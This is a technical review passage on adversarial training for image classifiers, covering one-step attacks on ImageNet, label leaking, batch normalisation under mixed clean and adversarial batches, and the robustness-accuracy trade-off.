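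Training also began with 10,000 updates on clean images alone, so that Kurakin and colleagues could start many experiments from the same partly trained model. They found no statistically significant harm from this delay. Delaying the adversarial examples by up to 40,000 updates changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

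### Choosing the attack

An appendix compares one-step attacks for use in training. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with each attack for 90,000 updates, and tested most of them against FGSM:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Random sign for each pixel | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
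| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| Step that flattens the output distribution | 76.4% | 54.8% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Step towards the least-likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |

Random noise gave no protection, as on MNIST. The highest score, 83.2% for FGSM, is more than eight points above the same network's clean accuracy, a sign that the test was faulty. Training with either of the two targeted attacks worked about equally well and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Kurakin and colleagues chose the attack that targets the least-likely class.

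The result for the predicted label is puzzling. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the two versions of FGSM produce the same perturbation. Yet training on one gave 83.2% and training on the other gave 40.0%. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain the difference.

They also tried adding the gradient rescaled to an L2 length of $\varepsilon$. This left clean accuracy at 76.8%, but accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack at $\varepsilon = 16$ was only 22.5%. The small size of the perturbation probably explains much of the low accuracy under attack. Inception v3 normally takes 299 × 299 colour images, or about 268,000 values, so an L2 length of 16 changes a typical value by only 16/√268,000, or 0.03 on a scale of 255, which means the network was training on almost clean images.

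*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) argues for FGSM instead, reasoning that training needs strong attacks and that FGSM was stronger than either targeted version in its experiments. This ranking did not hold on the undefended Inception v3, where FGSM reduced accuracy to 31% to 37% for budgets from 2 to 32, while the one-step least-likely-class attack reduced it to 27% to 31% for budgets from 2 to 16.

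### Results on ImageNet

The main results below are for the least-likely-class attack in both training and testing. The deeper model is Inception v3 with two extra blocks of layers.

| Model and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3, mixed | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
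| Deeper model, ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper model, mixed | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Mixed training raised accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$ from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. But the trained network was slightly more accurate at $\varepsilon = 8$ than at $\varepsilon = 2$. This could not happen under a worst-case attack, because every perturbation allowed at $\varepsilon = 2$ is also allowed at $\varepsilon = 8$. The one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 8$ must therefore have missed damaging perturbations closer to the clean image.

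Adversarial training did little to protect the network against iterative attacks. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack at $\varepsilon = 16$, the trained network scored 1.5% and the baseline 0.7%. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the scores were still only 29.1% and 23.3%. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the baseline at every $\varepsilon$, with 23.2% against 25.9% at $\varepsilon = 16$. Replacing the rectified linear units with functions that level off or decline for large inputs helped against some iterative attacks, but the best of these variants scored only 2.4% against the least-likely-class attack at $\varepsilon = 16$.

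The recipe did better on MNIST. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) also replaced half of each batch, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and random budgets. Its MNIST network kept 60.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on the 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network with 92.3% clean accuracy fell to 9.2% at $\varepsilon = 4$ on the 0-to-255 scale. Single-step training can still fail in this way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while it still resisted the FGSM attack used in training.

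Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples as a remedy, but this took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy significantly and did not make the models robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Researchers do now train on iterative attacks at ImageNet scale, but with fewer steps. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses three PGD steps instead of ten, and reports clean accuracies of about 64% to 65% for the widely used ResNet-50 network.

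### Model size

After mixed training, the deeper model in the table was slightly more accurate under attack than standard Inception v3, though it had also been more accurate before, and it lost slightly less clean accuracy. Adding layers changes many things at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also varied Inception v3's width alone. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor $\rho$ between 0.5 and 2, and trained one ordinary and one adversarially trained network at each size. Doubling $\rho$ doubles both the input and output channels of a convolution, which roughly quadruples its parameters, so the largest network had about sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

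Robustness here is accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on clean images, because larger networks were also more accurate on clean images. For the standard-width network in the table, at $\varepsilon = 16$, mixed training raises this ratio from 0.38 to 0.95. Ordinary networks were most robust at an intermediate width. For adversarially trained networks, the ratio under one-step attacks rose steadily with width and approached 1 at double width. Under iterative attacks it also tended to rise, with some exceptions, but never came near 1.

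Mądry and colleagues likewise found that resisting strong attacks takes much more capacity than classifying clean images. They explained that a boundary that keeps its distance from every training example can be far more complicated than one that only separates the classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a fitted trend in which attack success drops by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This result is only loosely comparable because its tests mostly used random perturbations, masks and natural changes to the images, which don't involve gradients.

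### Label leaking

In a separate experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 87.0% of adversarial images at $\varepsilon = 16$. At least 10.4% of the 50,000 validation images, or 5,200, must therefore have been misclassified when clean but classified correctly when perturbed. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class step was more accurate on clean images (77.3%) than on adversarial images at $\varepsilon = 16$ (72.0%).

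Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. By their definition, a label leaks when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example computed with the true label, but misclassifies one computed without it. The formula for the gradient shows where the label enters. For cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$$

The first term depends only on the image and the network, while the second depends on $y$. FGSM shifts each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the total at that pixel.

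In the two-input logistic regression with $w = (3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every example with label $+1$ shifts by $(-0.1, -0.1)$ and every example with label $-1$ by $(+0.1, +0.1)$, so the shift reveals the label. A linear model cannot use this information, because the shift always moves its output the wrong way. A deep network can, because it can learn to respond one way to a small shift and the opposite way to the full shift.

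In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network trained on FGSM examples can infer the label from the perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using only FGSM examples, until the networks lost their resistance to PGD. Then they gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network's prediction matched it. An ordinary network should match less than 10% of the time, since the attack pushes away from the given label. The network trained at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ matched more than 90% of the time, and the one trained at 8/255 matched up to about 40% of the time. In one plotted example, small steps along the perturbation still fooled the network, while steps close to the full $\varepsilon$ made it predict the label used to compute the perturbation.

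The response can depend heavily on a single channel. Removing one channel from the first layer of another of their networks reduced its accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. These networks were trained without clean examples, so the numbers don't apply to the mixed batches of 2016, but the experiment shows that a network can infer a label from a one-step perturbation.

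*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these patterns to the triggers that an attacker plants in training data to control a model's predictions. Its method keeps a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalizes new perturbations that resemble it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this raised a single-step method's final accuracy under 10-step PGD from 0% to 34%, while its accuracy under FGSM fell from 76.6% to a more believable 44.2%.

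The least-likely-class attack avoids the direct leak because it takes its target from the network's own output, so it has no access to the right answer when the network misclassifies a clean image. Iterative attacks use the true label, but they recompute the gradient at every step, and Kurakin and colleagues presumed that this makes the result too varied for the network to recognise. This protection depends on taking enough steps and keeping them small, because He and colleagues saw the same failure in multi-step training with few iterations or large steps.

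FGSM can still be misleading as a test when training does not use labels. The CIFAR-10 network of Na and colleagues trained only on least-likely-class steps, but scored 95.2% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$, above its clean accuracy of 92.3%. They found that the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and the FGSM image turned slightly negative for $\varepsilon$ between about 1 and 3. Once the correlation is negative, moving further along the original direction lowers the loss. Gradients at the two kinds of adversarial image stayed similar, which would explain why training on one affects the other. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports one-step perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it, and finds a few of them even before robustness collapses.

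For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the predicted one, or increasing the divergence between the output distributions on clean and perturbed images, as virtual adversarial training does. They also re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Nobody had noticed the leakage because the network's error was still higher on adversarial examples than on clean ones at every $\varepsilon$ they listed.

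### Why clean accuracy fell

Joint training improved clean accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 0.8 points on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this is because adversarial training acts as a regulariser. On a small dataset, the main problem is overfitting, and a regulariser helps by narrowing the gap between training and test error. ImageNet models still make many errors on their training images, and for them a regulariser can raise training error by more than it narrows the gap. They therefore recommended adversarial training when a model overfits or when security matters enough to justify a small loss of clean accuracy.

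Some of their other results fit this account poorly. Inception v3 already used dropout, label smoothing (which slightly softens the one-class target) and weight decay. Disabling dropout or label smoothing reduced clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points, when it should have restored clean accuracy if the network had too much regularisation. It also raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 1 to 1.5 points, while reducing weight decay lowered both accuracies. A small dataset does not guarantee a benefit either, since adversarial training helped or hurt in Nøkland's CIFAR-10 experiments depending on the preprocessing.

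### The inference about transfer attacks

The failure against iterative attacks would matter less if those attacks worked only with access to the model. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one undefended network, kept those that fooled it, and measured what share also fooled another. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random initialisations, at $\varepsilon = 16$, 56% to 58% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 41% to 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class method. They thought iterative attacks might transfer less because they overfit to the source network's parameters.

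Part of this difference comes from the filtering. The basic iterative method fools its source network more often than FGSM does, so more of its examples are counted. Without the filter, FGSM caused a 52% error rate in the other copy and the basic iterative method 50% to 51%. The iterative least-likely-class method was weaker, at 32% to 35%, and some of those errors would have occurred on clean images anyway.

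Kurakin and colleagues inferred from the filtered rates that mixed training indirectly protects against transfer attacks. They reasoned that the trained network resists one-step examples, which transfer well, and that the iterative examples that defeat it transfer poorly. But the source and target networks in these tests were all undefended. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the inference in 2017 by attacking an adversarially trained network with one-step examples from other models.

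## Batch normalisation when clean and adversarial inputs are mixed

By 2019, researchers had found that mixing clean and adversarial images in every batch, as Kurakin and colleagues did, could weaken a network that used batch normalisation. Normalising the two kinds of image separately helps, but later experiments have cast doubt on the original explanation of why it helps.

### Batch statistics and running averages

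Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to speed up training. With it, an ImageNet classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Take one activation, meaning one number computed inside the network, with values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ over a batch of $m$ images. The layer computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

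where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other parameters, so it can restore the original mean and spread if that lowers the loss. In a convolutional network, the layer computes one mean and one variance per channel, over all images in the batch and all positions in each image.

At test time, a prediction should depend only on the image, so the layer uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, usually running averages collected during training.

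Ioffe and Szegedy assumed that all examples in a batch come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that an activation is −1 and 1 on two clean images, and 0 and 4 on two adversarial ones.

| Images | Values | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 0, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pooled | −1, 1, 0, 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

The pooled variance is larger than 2.5, the average of the two variances, because it includes the distance between the means. Before scaling and shifting, normalising each pair with its own statistics gives −1 and 1. Normalising with the pooled statistics gives −1.07 and 0 for the clean pair and −0.53 and 1.60 for the adversarial pair, so neither pair has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This need not harm the network, since later layers can adapt to a fixed change of scale and offset.

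The example also suggests why Kurakin and colleagues needed both clean and adversarial images in each batch. If batches alternated between the two, the network would normalise each kind with its own statistics during training but with averages over both kinds at test time.

### Separate layers for clean and adversarial images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet, giving clean and adversarial losses equal weight. They computed the adversarial examples with 30 steps of PGD, aimed at a random wrong class, with $\varepsilon = 16$ on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's accuracy kept falling as the same kind of attack was given more steps, and was 20.9% at 2,000 steps. They then removed the clean images from training in stages. With none left, robust accuracy rose to 39.2%, and extra attack steps no longer reduced it much.

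Xie and Yuille explained this with the two-domain hypothesis that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, which one set of batch statistics cannot describe well. To test it, they gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images but shared all the convolutional filters. They also tried group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image.

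| Training images and normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only, batch normalisation | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both, separate batch normalisation (adversarial layers in use) | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both, group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Both changes recovered nearly all the robustness lost when clean images were added to training. The network with separate layers classified 79.3% of clean images correctly when using its clean layers, compared with 78.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way. The running means and variances also differed clearly between the two sets of layers, which Xie and Yuille took as further support for their hypothesis.

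They also noticed a smaller problem. Even when they trained only on adversarial images, the variance within a batch did not always match the running average that replaces it at test time. Using the running averages during the last ten epochs of training raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

A practical drawback of separate layers is that the user must choose a set without knowing whether an image is clean or adversarial. Using the adversarial layers for every image gives 38.3% accuracy on adversarial images but only 64.4% on clean ones, 2.1 points more than training without clean images. Using the clean layers raises clean accuracy to 79.3% but leaves the network with almost no robustness to attack. In a later CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean layers of such a network had an accuracy of 0.1% under AutoAttack.

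### AdvProp: separation for clean accuracy

The choice disappears if clean accuracy is the only goal. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial examples purely as extra training data, in a method called AdvProp. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute an adversarial version of every image in a clean batch, with the network running on an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers.
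2. Pass the clean batch through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and adjust the parameters.

At test time, the user discards the auxiliary layers, which add only 0.5% to the parameters of a large network.

AdvProp used much weaker attacks than Xie and Yuille, with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and at most five PGD steps. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then the most accurate published network trained without extra data, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger version, B8, reached 85.5%. B7's accuracy rose more on harder images, from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen for their difficulty, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with their local textures replaced.

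Larger networks benefited more. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, since a larger network has more capacity to overfit. The gains also mean that the loss of clean accuracy Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet was not inevitable.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks without separate batch normalisation layers, first on adversarial examples and then fine-tuning on clean images. This raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 84.8%, a gain about half as large as AdvProp's, but left the smaller B3 0.2 points below ordinary training.

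### Statistics, or scale and shift?

A second set of batch normalisation layers adds separate scales and shifts as well as separate statistics. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) tested whether the separate statistics were necessary by training ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. With fully shared layers, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. It stayed above 34% with fully separate layers, and sharing the statistics while separating the scales and shifts worked just as well.

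They then replaced batch normalisation with group or layer normalisation, which compute statistics within each image. Both networks lost almost all their robustness until they had separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial inputs. The two-domain hypothesis predicts no such loss, because neither method pools statistics across images.

The group normalisation result contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille measured. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger test attack, which counts any wrong answer as a success instead of targeting one random class. They also trained with 2 PGD steps, whereas Xie and Yuille used 30. In a related experiment, Xie and Yuille attributed a rise in robust accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0% mainly to using 30 training steps instead of 10, so the test attack may not fully explain the difference.

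In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested statistics and scales separately. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. Where a network has two sets of statistics or scales, the table gives results for the set used with adversarial images.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
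|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |

The fully shared network had looked robust under 10-step PGD, with 49.8% at 8/255, but fell to 7.0% under AutoAttack. This result also weakens one of the exceptions Xie and Yuille allowed, that shared layers were safe on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, where they thought the two domains might be closer together.

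At 16/255, separate scales and shifts recovered all the robustness of fully separate layers, while separate statistics recovered less than half. Zhang and colleagues say their findings refute the earlier claims about statistics. That is too strong for 8/255, where separate statistics alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.0% to 43.0%. There was also no real need to switch statistics at test time at 8/255, because the network with separate statistics reached 89.2% on clean images and still 43.0% under AutoAttack when it used the clean statistics for both.

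The table is also limited as evidence because separate scales and shifts can do everything that separate statistics do. In the four-value example, the pooled statistics turn the clean pair into −1.07 and 0. A scale of 1.87 and a shift of 1 then give −1 and 1, exactly as separate statistics would. A scale of 0.94 and a shift of −0.5 do the same for the adversarial pair. Separate scales and shifts should therefore help even if pooled statistics were the only problem.

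Xie and Yuille had plotted the statistics of clean images against those of adversarial images, each with its own scales and shifts. Zhang and colleagues compared the statistics more directly by using the same scales and shifts for both, and the difference almost vanished. In an ordinarily trained network, random noise of size 16/255 moved the statistics about as far as an adversarial perturbation of the same size, although the noise left accuracy at 86.6% and the attack reduced it to zero.

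They also replaced the normalisation statistics of a trained network. With the adversarial scales and shifts, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.6% using statistics recomputed on clean images and 46.2% using the original statistics. With the clean scales and shifts, robust accuracy was close to zero whether the statistics came from clean or adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues instead hypothesise that the shared network must learn two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, which conflict unless each has some parameters of its own. To test this, they shared all the normalisation layers but gave the network separate final linear layers for clean and adversarial inputs. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the adversarial layer reached 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the clean layer 1.3%. Separating the final layers therefore helped, but less than separating the normalisation layers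 did.

An alternative to separate parameters is to use one set of parameters for all images and penalise the KL divergence between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way, and it reached 68.9% accuracy on clean images and 23.6% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the fully separate network when it uses its adversarial layers.

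Scales and shifts have limited effect without suitable filters. Xie and Yuille fine-tuned the normalisation layers of a network trained only on adversarial images, using clean images, and raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Fine-tuning an ordinary network's normalisation layers on adversarial images gave 0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) got moderate robustness from the same method in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, but it failed when they left the other layers at their random starting values.

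The evidence is against the two-domain hypothesis as an explanation for why joint training fails. Joint training also fails without batch statistics, and the statistics of clean and adversarial images hardly differ once the parameters match. But if those statistics are nearly the same, the two-task hypothesis does not explain why separate statistics alone helped so much at 8/255. The older two-domain explanation is also still in use. *DisCoPatch* (2025), for example, cites the different distributions of clean and adversarial samples as a reason batch normalisation struggles in adversarial settings.

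### Splitting only during training

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) removed the need to choose between sets of normalisation layers at test time by passing every image through the main set. During training, adversarial images pass through the main layers and clean images through auxiliary ones. A penalty pulls the internal representation of each adversarial image towards that of its clean version, and a further change keeps this penalty from conflicting with classification.

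To isolate the effect of the split, Waseda and colleagues added it to a simple version of their method. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it raised the accuracy of the large WideResNet-34-10 from 41.2% to 47.3% under AutoAttack and from 86.3% to 87.1% on clean images. For ResNet-18, the gains were about 1.5 points on both. They attribute the gains to keeping clean and adversarial statistics separate, but the split also separated the scales and shifts, so the experiment does not show which separation mattered.

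With the full method, ResNet-18 reached 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 42.4% for adversarial-only training. The method still loses some clean accuracy. With the auxiliary layers in use, the network reached 92.8% on clean images but only 2.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Removing or replacing batch normalisation

Another approach is to remove batch normalisation. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reported that it reduces robustness by itself. A 2022 method removed it from ResNet-50 and trained on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. This gave 74.1% clean accuracy, 2 points below ordinary training, and 23.6% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training with batch normalisation gave 59.3% and 13.6% respectively. However, Rebuffi and colleagues noted that removing the layers hurt robustness against stronger attacks.

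The drop in clean accuracy can also be larger. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limited how much each layer could amplify its input and found that removing batch normalisation made networks more robust, but harder to train and noticeably less accurate on test data.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, offer a theoretical reason for the vulnerability. They prove that a network's sensitivity to its input can grow exponentially with depth, even if none of its weight matrices can enlarge a vector. Repeated normalisation can magnify a tiny component that one input has and a nearly identical input lacks. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, noise that added such components reduced accuracy much more than noise of the same level without them. The proof concerns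 worst-case weights in a network whose layers normalise by the current inputs, so it does not directly cover a network that uses fixed running averages at test time.

A less drastic option is to estimate the batch statistics more accurately. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, replaced the batch mean and variance with shrinkage estimates, which accept some bias to lower the average error. They proved that these estimates are more accurate under attack, but they modelled the attack as random noise from a broad family, whereas a real attacker chooses each perturbation to cause errors.

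Joint training can also fail in vision transformers, even though they normally use layer normalisation, which does not depend on batch statistics. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained the transformer ViT-B16 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with all parameters shared, it reached 82.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under 40-step PGD at 4/255. They then gave clean and adversarial images separate classification tokens, which are learned vectors that the transformer processes alongside the image. The second token added only 768 parameters to 86 million. With the adversarial token, robust accuracy was 49.9% and clean accuracy 77.7%. With the clean token, clean accuracy was 83.6%, about one percentage point above ordinary training, but robust accuracy was almost zero.

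The user again has to choose between the clean and adversarial tokens, but a weighted average of the two gives a single network that falls between the two modes. Moving the weight towards the adversarial token smoothly lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness. Averaging the output probabilities of the two modes gives a somewhat better balance, but requires running the network twice for every image.

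## How much weight the clean examples should get

A network that uses the same parameters for every image has to balance clean accuracy against robustness. In joint training, the mixing weight $\alpha$ sets this balance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$, and the ImageNet recipe of Kurakin and colleagues was equivalent to an $\alpha$ of about 0.77. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the clean term and gives the adversarial-only training of Mądry and colleagues.

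### The case for each objective

The clean image is an input the attack may choose, since $\delta = 0$ is within the budget. The worst-case loss is therefore never lower than the clean loss, so a network with a small worst-case loss must also do well on clean images. By this reasoning, a separate clean term is redundant. Mądry and colleagues valued the adversarial-only objective because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds.

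In practice, the adversarial loss is rarely small after training. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial-only training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. When a network cannot fit every perturbed image, adversarial-only training gives no separate credit for classifying the clean version correctly if the perturbed version is wrong. Small networks trained only on PGD examples could end up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers.

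*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the same networks trained with PGD either on adversarial examples alone or on batches that were half clean. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half adversarial | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.3% / 29.5% | 99.4% / 95.3% | 99.4% / 95.1% |
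| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.3% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 89.5% | 97.4% / 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 92.2% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 69.1% | 89.6% / 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | 92.2% / 0.1% | 88.3% / 55.6% | 86.5% / 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 92.2% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 37.6% | 79.6% / 41.9% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including clean images raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 4. On MNIST at 0.3, it raised clean accuracy by almost 2 points and lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point. But the robust figures come from PGD, which greatly overstated the robustness of the jointly trained ResNet-18 with shared normalisation layers, so including clean images may reduce robustness more than the table shows.

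### A case where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a classification task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ inputs each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

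Together, though, the weak inputs are very informative. Their average has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attack with $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak input from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is far too small to change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

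A classifier that combines both sources has to decide what to do when they disagree. On clean data, they disagree in the 5% of cases where $x_1$ is wrong, so it should follow the weak inputs. Under attack, they disagree in the 95% of cases where $x_1$ is right, so it should follow $x_1$. The attack makes the two situations look alike. If the classifier follows $x_1$ in a share $q$ of disagreements, and the small error of the average is ignored, then

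$$\text{clean accuracy} = 1 - 0.05q, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 0.95q$$

At $q = 0.2$, clean accuracy is 99% and robust accuracy is 19%. At $q = 0.8$, they are 96% and 76%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do better, because a clean error rate of $e$ limits robust accuracy to $19e$. This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training data would not help.

The example also shows that a moderate clean weight may have no effect. If training minimised the weighted error rate directly, the best choice would be $q = 1$ for any $\alpha$ below 0.95 and $q = 0$ for any $\alpha$ above it, so equal weights would give the same classifier as adversarial-only training. Real networks respond more gradually, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

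Researchers disagree about whether natural images impose such a limit. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) describes tasks in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, but every simple classifier is vulnerable. In these tasks, the simple classifier with the lowest adversarial loss has a very high clean loss, so researchers who search only simple classifiers would see a trade-off that a richer set would remove. The robust classifier may have to be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one. This fits the finding that robustness requires larger networks, but it doesn't show that a large enough network would lose no clean accuracy on natural images.

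The amount of data also matters. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added data, the improvement shrank, and then adversarial training began to lower clean accuracy. This supports Kurakin and colleagues' view that adversarial training acts as a regulariser.

### Logit pairing on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on iterative adversarial examples did not make ImageNet networks robust. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried again with PGD, which uses random starting points. They reported that training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, with equal weight on the two losses, performed better than training on adversarial examples alone. They called this method mixed-minibatch PGD. Training Inception v3 took about six days, with 50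 processors computing gradients on 1,600 images per update.

They then added a penalty called adversarial logit pairing. If $z(x)$ is the vector of logits for image $x$, the loss for a batch of $m$ images becomes

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}) \big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the mixed clean and adversarial loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image the logits (4, 1) and its adversarial version (2.5, 2). Both predictions are the same, but the penalty is $1.5^2 + 1^2 = 3.25$. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training only teaches the network that both images show, say, a cat. Logit pairing adds the information that one is a version of the other.

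The reported gain from logit pairing was large on ImageNet. Under white-box attacks with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ aimed at a chosen wrong class, the lowest accuracy across the attacks was 0.7% for ordinary training, 3.9% for mixed-minibatch PGD and 27.9% for logit pairing. Clean accuracy was about 72%. The gains were modest on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

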